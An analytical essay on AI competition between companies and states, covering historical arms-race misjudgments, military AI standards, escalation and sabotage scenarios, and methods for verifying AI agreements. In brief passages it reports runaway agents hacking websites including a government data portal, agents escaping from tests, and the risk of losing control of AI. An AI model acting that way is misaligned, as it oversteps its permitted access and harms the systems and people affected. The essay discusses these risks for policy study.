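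There is better evidence that competition limited the size of the restraint. Anthropic set itself a wait of 14 days but wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei seems willing to accept a much longer wait with China still free to continue, as long as OpenAI and Google have to wait too. This suggests that American rivals do more than China to keep the voluntary wait short. Part of the difference may be because the 14-day rule is an experiment, while the law would be preparation for more capable models.

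Amodei rejects a full pause partly because of China. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote, but he also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, fear of a rival keeps him from supporting one now. If he would not, China is only one of his arguments for a decision he would make anyway.

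Amodei's answer would be informative, but his conduct in January will be harder to fake. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safety work and a competitor has just released a stronger model, he will have to choose between the extension he promised and the market position he says he has been willing to sacrifice.

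## Escalation between states: past arms races and military AI now

By January, Amodei will at least know which models his competitors have released, but governments preparing for war often have to decide without knowing what a rival has built. The public may not learn whether they were right until archives open decades later, so past arms races are easier to check than the present one. The best-known cases are famous partly because someone was badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments misjudge a rival. But they are good evidence of how these misjudgments began, who found them useful and what it took to correct them.

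### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German program. He assumed, correctly, that German physicists were as capable as his own and had seen the same possibilities. But the Germans had judged that a bomb would take immense effort and that nobody was likely to build one soon. They gave the work low priority at about the time the Americans moved from research to production.

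Compton's fear seems to have been genuine, and it was reasonable in 1942. It also helped him argue for a faster American program.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while some reports remained unexplained, such as those indicating that Germany had enough raw material. His caution was reasonable, because agents could report only that they had not seen a bomb project. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense.

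Better evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a team that followed Allied troops to seize German laboratories and papers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later wrote that documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 were "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons. He was less certain at the time and wanted to investigate further, but the Americans still had strong evidence eight months before they tested their first bomb.

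The Manhattan Project continued because the United States was still at war with Japan. Its aim shifted gradually from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan, which had none. Fear of Germany had been a good reason to start the project but could not justify finishing it, so the people in charge needed a new reason.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left before Christmas 1944 because his reason for working on the bomb no longer applied. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, published 41 years later, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the usual story of Rotblat leaving on ethical grounds is too simple. The change of target is well documented even without Rotblat's recollection.

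### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air show in Moscow on July 13, 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers. US Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many and eventually forecast some 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a study published by the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains how analysts reached this number. They estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory, assumed that it ran two shifts and grew more efficient as American factories did, and added a second factory that nobody had seen. They also believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American bases and cities, which would take about 500 bombers. The production forecast therefore seemed to confirm what they already believed about Soviet intentions.

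A group of CIA economists led by Ed Proctor checked the forecast against the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten, so output was about half the forecast. The Air Force replied that the CIA had failed to see the other planes.

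The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 let both sides drop the argument. Analysts could say that the Soviets had given up bombers to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which preserved the belief about Soviet intentions. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records how the official estimates then fell:

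| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Estimated Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. Historians usually put the true number at about four.

The estimators knew their evidence was thin, but decided that a lack of firm evidence of missiles did not mean there were none. By August 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the missile maker Convair, knew from his company's experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests. He inferred that the CIA was missing or hiding the rest. Over the following months, the same shortage of tests instead led the CIA's analysts to doubt the forecast.

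Lanphier took his suspicion to Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president. Symington told President Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower had reason to doubt this but could not say why, because Symington did not know about the U-2 spy planes flying over the Soviet Union.

The Air Force could use a high estimate of Soviet forces to argue for more bombers and missiles, and the Democrats could use it as a political issue. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, produced much lower estimates. These interests help explain which estimates were high and which were low, but even the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. The shock of Sputnik, the scarcity of evidence and military planners' demands for a number affected everyone's estimates.

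Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also benefited. In February 1959, he announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. This was a bluff, but it made the Soviet Union look stronger and helped the US Air Force argue for a larger budget.

Spy satellites did most to correct the belief. The first successful CORONA flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, and analysts could then rule out suspected missile sites one after another. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in the spring of 1961 that very few ICBMs were operational.

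The Air Force's intelligence chief still rejected the new estimate. In his dissent, recorded in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), he put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and predicted about 250 by mid-1963. By the time he dissented, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs in response to the Soviet successes of 1957. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap actually favored the United States by 1961, and probably had since 1959.

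The alarm had some basis. The same September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. The Soviet Union did eventually build a large ICBM force, which a later estimate in the State Department's historical series put at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

The American buildup may have contributed to the Soviet one. But American analysts believed in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. If so, the Soviets would probably have built many of the later missiles even without the American buildup.

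### Soviet biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international convention banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in a 1999 memoir that he and his colleagues believed, wrongly, that the United States was secretly doing the same.

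The Americans may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about continuing work on biological weapons. The aim may have been to make the Soviets waste money, but the method was dangerous.

The belief that the Americans were cheating benefited the officials who ran the program, since it brought them money, institutes and staff, and let scientists think of their work as defensive. It is less clear whether the leaders who authorized the program believed it. They may have wanted the weapons anyway and used the claim to justify the work to their scientists.

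The convention did not provide for routine inspections, so a Soviet scientist who doubted the story could not check it, and the United States could not easily disprove it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The program's secrecy began to fail only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain.

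Alibek changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991 and finding no offensive program. By his account, his superiors needed the accusation to be true and still wanted to present the trip as evidence of an American program, and he resigned soon afterward. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet program in 1992.

### A rival that was real

A government that learned from these cases to discount every alarming report would have been wrong about the first Soviet atomic bomb. According to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation, American officials and scientists generally thought that 1953 was the earliest probable date for it, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. They were wrong even though American intelligence had correctly judged, five years earlier, that Germany would not have a bomb in time for the war.

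Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow information about the bomb's design, so secrecy had not preserved the American lead. President Truman responded to the Soviet test by pressing ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948, so American restraint might not have stopped them. But the advantage that Truman gained by racing lasted only from the first American test in 1952 until the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

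### Accepting more risk in military AI

Supporters of faster military AI often compare it to the nuclear arms race. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that these supporters have learned the wrong lesson from that race. During the Cold War, engineers developed numerical limits on acceptable danger for nuclear power and other critical systems. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and some AI safety organizations now use the race with China to justify abandoning these limits.

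A risk threshold is the level of danger above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers should aim for a risk 10,000 times smaller. Engineers similarly grade safety systems by how often they may fail when needed, from up to once in ten times in the lowest of four standard grades to no more than once in 10,000 in the highest.

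Starr thought engineers should calculate such risks and society, through its elected representatives, should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now do both. They call the accompanying change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AI companies use the term for arguments that a general-purpose model will not cause a catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe precisely or saying how often the system may fail.

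A model can therefore pass a company's safety tests without anyone having established that it can pick out a military target. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and Khlaaf and West want military AI to be certified the same way. General tests of puzzle-solving can't substitute for that certification.

Errors also accumulate when the military links several AI systems. Suppose one system transcribes an intercepted call, another translates it and a third identifies a target, and each is right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right only 86 percent of the time. Khlaaf and West point to Israel's use of foundation models in Gaza to transcribe and translate communications despite evidence that they perform poorly in Arabic. Another Israeli system estimated the number of civilians in an area from cellphone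 data, which missed children without phones and people whose phones were off.

Some think lower standards for military AI could weaken the United States against China. Commercial models give an adversary new ways to attack military systems, such as tampering with training data or stealing a model similar to the one the military uses. A military that rushed to deploy AI for fear of falling behind might therefore lose an advantage it already had.

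Khlaaf and West, who both work at the AI Now Institute, make a stronger case about engineering than about causes. They show that people use race claims to oppose careful testing, but they do not identify a numerical limit that the Pentagon relaxed because of China. The Cold War is also a less reassuring model than they suggest. Starr's proposed limits were for power plants, and the missile gap shows how easily weapons policy could avoid such limits. AI models have improved greatly since the paper appeared in April 2025, but even a better model needs a measured failure rate for each military use.

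In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth warned against moving too slowly, which is more direct evidence that the race affects standards. The memo shows what the Pentagon's leaders wanted, but not how many weapons they have fielded with less testing as a result.

### Companies that refuse weapons work

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika referred to a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead.

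Both statements may be right, but they don't show that democracies needed Google to work on weapons. Other American companies were already supplying military AI. If someone else would have done the work anyway, Google's refusal did little to endanger national defense. If Google's technology was so much better that its refusal mattered, the company could not also excuse itself by saying it was replaceable. To justify the change on defense grounds, Google would have had to identify something important that the military could not get elsewhere.

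In early 2026, Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance tested how replaceable a supplier is. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 3).

Whether Anthropic's refusal made a difference depends on the terms OpenAI accepted as well as how fast it stepped in, so this case may support the replacement excuse less strongly than it first appears to. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement still allowed broad military use, including surveillance of Americans. If OpenAI kept some of the limits Anthropic wanted, the refusal may have achieved part of its purpose.

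The Pentagon also made Anthropic easier to replace by punishing it for refusing, which gave the next company a reason to agree. A government can thus help make the replacement excuse true, and a company that gives in can then cite the pressure as proof that refusing was pointless. Customers gave companies a reason to refuse, sending Anthropic's app to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

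The dispute came the same week that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company had decided that competition justified giving up that restraint, but it then accepted a serious loss to keep its ban on particular uses. One possible reason is that such a ban is easier to keep than a promise to stop development, since a company can refuse a contract and still build its next model.

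### Building first and writing rules later

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported that an internal memo of November 30, 2026, set October 1, 2027, as the target date for starting operations. A single command could apply consistent tests to systems that separate offices now buy for themselves. But its budget would depend on the importance of autonomous weapons, much as the Air Force's budget depended on the Soviet missile threat.

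International rules will probably come later. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to write a text and left open whether it would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

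If both timetables hold, the American command will have been operating for more than a year when the experts finish. By then, officers will have trained with its weapons and companies will have contracts to supply them, so a strict limit will be harder to accept than it would be today. But negotiators would also know more about how the weapons behave, which could help them write better rules.

### How an AI race could lead to war

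Developing military AI does not make war inevitable. Rendall and colleagues describe several dangers that could reinforce each other. Put in order, they suggest a path like this:

1. Two governments that cannot tell how powerful each other's AI is fall into a security dilemma, and both speed up.
2. Both let AI handle more military decisions, so commanders have less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have given assurances about human control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker state that is losing ground might still be tempted to automate a launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.
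3. A crisis begins, perhaps over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. One side may have secretly compromised the other's networks, so both may go into the confrontation expecting to win.
4. One government comes to fear that waiting will make it helpless. It might believe, for instance, that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its missile submarines or build a leakproof missile defense. It decides to strike while it still can.

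The path could end at any of these points. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might also help governments avoid war by giving them better information or helping to monitor agreements. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI. But a government that doesn't trust those countermeasures may still be quick to fire, so its decision-makers would need to be reassured before a crisis began.

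Self-justifying narratives can do the most damage at the first and last steps of escalation. An exaggerated account of a rival's progress can lead a state to start a buildup, and can later lead its leaders to believe they have no time left. The account would also be hard to correct after a first strike, because the attack would destroy much of the evidence of what the rival would have done.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

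Some strategists think states would be justified in attacking a dangerous AI project before it gave a rival control over them. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect others to sabotage it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, which is supposed to deter nuclear war. Possible attacks range from covertly disrupting a training run to bombing a data center.

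The best argument for the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors is that it might prevent a race to dominance. If every government knew that rivals would disable any AI project aimed at dominance, none would gain much by starting one. They also recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that, without such deterrence, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid losing to a rival.

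Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made this case in their 2025 reply, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and David Abecassis of MIRI listed changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. A cyberattack might not stop a project for long, and bombing a data center in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless, especially while many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction.

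A preventive attack remains possible, though. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments' disbelief in AI's potential makes such an attack less likely today, but it also makes them slower to guard against losing control of AI. As they take the technology more seriously, they may become more careful with their own systems and more willing to attack a rival's.

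A simplified example shows how the decision to sabotage a rival can depend on the estimated chance that the rival will dominate. Suppose a government considers domination by its rival exactly as bad as nuclear war, and expects sabotage to halve the chance of domination but carry a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. Sabotage then makes sense only if the chance of domination is above 10 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent, the government should hold back.

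In February 1960, American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1961 by a factor of at least 5.6, based on the high end of the later estimate. A similar error would turn the 2 percent chance into about 11 percent and make the attack look justified. The government could be sincere and still start a war that was wrong by its own values. Underestimating a real threat could do just as much harm, as the Soviet bomb of 1949 shows. American analysts eventually corrected the missile estimates by photographing the places where launchers would have to be, but a photograph of a data center does not reveal whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

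## Verification and shared records between rivals

In 2025, an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development. Vance said he did not know, partly because of the arms race. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote his answer in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes a device that could help settle such questions.

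Verification means checking that another party is keeping a commitment. If Americans could check whether China had paused, neither Vance nor his critics could assume the answer that suited them. They might still find that China was racing, in which case Vance's argument would be justified.

Verification also makes it safer to promise restraint. Companies that accept rules want their rivals to accept them too, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, and governments may refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see that other governments are doing the same. In the assurance game described earlier, being careful was the better choice if the chance that the rival was careful exceeded 2/3. Suppose a developer puts that chance at 50 percent and so plans to race, but then learns that an inspection of the rival found nothing. If the inspection detects 80 percent of racing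 rivals and has no false positives, the chance that the rival is careful rises to 83 percent, and being careful becomes the developer's better choice. A detection rate just above 50 percent would have been enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification helps by making a penalty for racing enforceable. A developer gains one point by racing against a careful rival, so with a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed two points to deter racing.

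### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a government would need to confirm about a rival's large AI projects:

1. The rival used its chips as it declared.
2. The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
3. Known data centers are doing no other large-scale AI work.
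4. The rival has no hidden data centers.

A rival that wants to cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. For example, if inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations of the first three kinds but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data center.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting declared data centers immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer could spread one training run across many small sites.

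IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by measuring how long it takes to respond to trusted servers. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another continent. But if someone extracts the private key the chip uses to sign its responses, another machine can respond in its place.

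### Checking what the chips are doing

To find out whether a known data center is running a secret project, inspectors could compare the work it declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose 100,000 chips run for 30 days and the operator can account for 95 percent of that computing time. The missing 5 percent equals 5,000 chips working all month. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as thousands of chips running for several months, so a small measurement error in a big data center could hide a project of that size.

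Inspectors also need to know that the declared work really happened. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for confirming that researchers ran the training they reported, uses random spot checks:

1. The researcher divides the training run into segments and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each, with a record of the data used.
2. After each pass through the data, the researcher publishes a hash of these records. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the records but does not reveal what is in them.
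3. A random number that did not exist before then determines which segments to check.
4. The checker re-runs those segments and compares the results with the saved ones.

The researcher cannot safely fake any segment, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the run. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching someone who misreported one record in 1,000. But checks on declared work cannot expose a training run that the developer left out.

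Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and hash all the information passing through. An auditor could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would test whether the declared work explained it. The operator could watch everything the auditor received, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the data center, though it would not prevent the computing itself.

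A cruder method is to connect chips in small groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry answers to customers but not the much larger data flow of an ordinary big training run. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but better distributed training methods could make the limit less effective.

### Proving something without revealing the model

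No developer will hand its model to a rival to prove that it follows the rules, but Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could let it prove this without revealing the model. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies an encrypted test, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved. The program can release as little as the word "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions of Confidential Computing.

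A mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the chip. *OVIG* (2026) says that such proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to use at scale for training large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a single answer from a model with less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation, and the checker follows a random path back from the output, testing whether each value follows from the ones before it. The checker must know how the model's parts connect and must assume that the developer committed to the right model.

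| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Chips missing from declared sites | Undeclared sites, and what the chips do | Usable now, with access | Location, size and layout of sites |
| Re-running parts of a training run | False records of declared work | Undeclared work | Research designs, but no data center that rival states both trust | Model, data and code, unless the facility is secure |
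| Recording network traffic as hashes | Undeclared results leaving a known site | Hidden sites and results carried out by other routes | A design without a demonstration device as of June | Little from the hashes, more if the secure facility leaks |
| Confidential Computing | Whether a declared model passes an agreed test | Other models, and dangers the test does not cover | Pilots, with doubtful security against states | Little beyond the result, if the chip is secure |

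The table leaves out whistleblowers and staff interviews, which Baker and colleagues consider the most readily available methods. Scher and Thiergart say most of the technical methods need years of research. Their admission is fairly credible because they worked at MIRI, which would like to show that governments could verify a halt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic about rules for data centers. It says governments could verify compliance within a few years if they made a serious effort. In 2026, though, IFP was still recommending that the US government coordinate building one fully verifiable data center.

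Governments that cannot wait can use cruder methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any AI chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough. It is much easier to check that a chip is off than that it is training a model slowly, so a strict halt may be easier to verify than the pacing Amodei wants.

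The easiest agreements to sign may also be hard to verify. Amodei ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He put a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, first and a speed limit on self-improving AI near the end. But a few people could misuse a model with very little computing power, while a race to self-improvement would probably occupy thousands of chips, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the race.

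### What inspections achieved in arms control

Inspectors had a clearer task under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each country's inspectors checking the other's work. Each also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. The inspections gave good evidence that both countries had destroyed the missiles they declared, but could not guarantee what either would build after the inspections ended.

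*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares AI to both missiles and biotechnology. Outsiders can notice the power and cooling that a large group of chips needs, much as they can notice a missile silo. But the same chips can serve customers, scientists and spies, just as one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Daley also describes a negotiation that failed over the number of inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government's number reflected how much doubt it had decided it could accept, rather than a scientific finding. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

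Scientists from several countries later spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for a comprehensive ban. American and Chinese engineers could likewise test ways of monitoring AI before their governments agreed on any limits, though they would have to work much faster.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet ships and aircraft, which had been harassing each other at close range, to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. It did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. In a 1985 study, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones credited the agreement with helping to reduce serious incidents, although better relations in the early 1970s may also have helped.

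Both navies were usually present at an incident, so each could compare the other's account with its own. After an AI incident, however, the company that ran the model may hold most of the evidence.

### Hotlines and incident records

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at their September 2026 summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to strengthen crisis communications between their armed forces. Runaway OpenAI agents had recently hacked several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that China was not under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other of this.

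A phone call alone would not be very convincing, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also say the attack was an accident. A shared record would help more if it gave details the other side could check, such as when the agents started, which addresses they contacted and when the company shut them down. Chinese officials could compare these details with logs from the attacked systems.

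The two governments have not settled what would go into such a record. The investor Stephen Wu asked in the same article whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* ("US President Donald Trump spoke with his Chinese counterpart Xi Jinping"), Trump said after meeting Xi in November that they had not discussed what minimum safeguards would mean. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

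Who attends the talks also matters. When the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against repeating this mismatch.

A more basic problem is that governments may have little to share. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), argue that leading US and Chinese companies do not currently provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents, though some states do. CAISI, the main federal testing agency, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*,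 in The Indian Express, reports that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but Lee and Hedlin point out that several agencies share the responsibility.

Rivals also need some agreement about the risks before they can interpret each other's incidents. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarizes the evidence without recommending policies. The American and Chinese governments both nominated experts to the panel that advised on its first full edition, published in January 2025. A joint assessment like this can give negotiators common terms, but it relies mostly on published research and cannot reveal what either side keeps private.

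### What rival companies have told each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. A company that publishes a result favorable to its rival is more believable when it also reports the rival's faults. But because the companies tested only public models, they learned little about each other's upcoming ones.

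In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported on unreleased models. In a joint statement, they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics but did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

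They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. This probably made it harder for attackers to repeat the work, but it also kept most outsiders from judging how serious the flaws were. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check one of them by running the code, while the other needed expert attention. The public could make neither kind of check in December, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

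The statement uses the replacement excuse, and the missing dates would have helped readers judge it. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is more plausible because two companies found weaknesses separately, but if one was six months behind the other, a pause might have given defenders valuable time. The US National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the statement as an apparent confirmation that they were continuing.

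### Cheating, spying and antitrust law

Even a high chance of detecting cheating is of little use if detection comes too late. Daley notes that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model. He recommends monitoring during training and agreeing on the consequences in advance. The limits will also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore think verification can give the world time to prepare defenses but cannot hold back a capability forever.

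Espionage is a harder problem, because information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. Records of chip use might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computers. Daley describes a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions increase doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis may not break the cycle, because AI that is good at spotting violations is also good at extracting secrets. The best available answer is to limit what inspectors can learn and let the inspected side check what the inspectors keep, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

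Antitrust law can hinder cooperation between companies in the same country. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow down could look like a conspiracy to restrict output, which the Sherman Act prohibits, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Sharing accident reports should be less risky than agreeing on release dates. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, so the law is a weak excuse for keeping an accident secret.

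Officials may also treat an honest inspection as proof of a threat. If inspectors find 100,000 chips where a rival expected 60,000, the owner may have followed every rule and still look as if it is preparing to dominate. False alarms will make this worse. If each inspection has a 1 percent chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, 100 inspections of an honest country have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation before imposing any penalties. The 1972 naval agreement gave officers a regular forum for such conversations.

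### Safety facts and capability facts

Learning about a rival's capabilities can increase the danger, as it usually did in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year, maybe a year and a half, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Independent estimates put the lead closer to seven months. If an exchange of information convinced him of the smaller figure, he might conclude that the country had less time to spare for safety.

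Facts about safety are usually better to share. A company that learns how a rival's agents escaped from a test can close the same hole in its own systems without learning how to build a stronger model. Proof that the rival is testing carefully also makes it harder to justify skipping tests. But these facts can also encourage racing. A competitor that hears about a six-week safety delay learns that it has six weeks to catch up. Before announcing a delay, a company may therefore want assurance that others will not exploit it.

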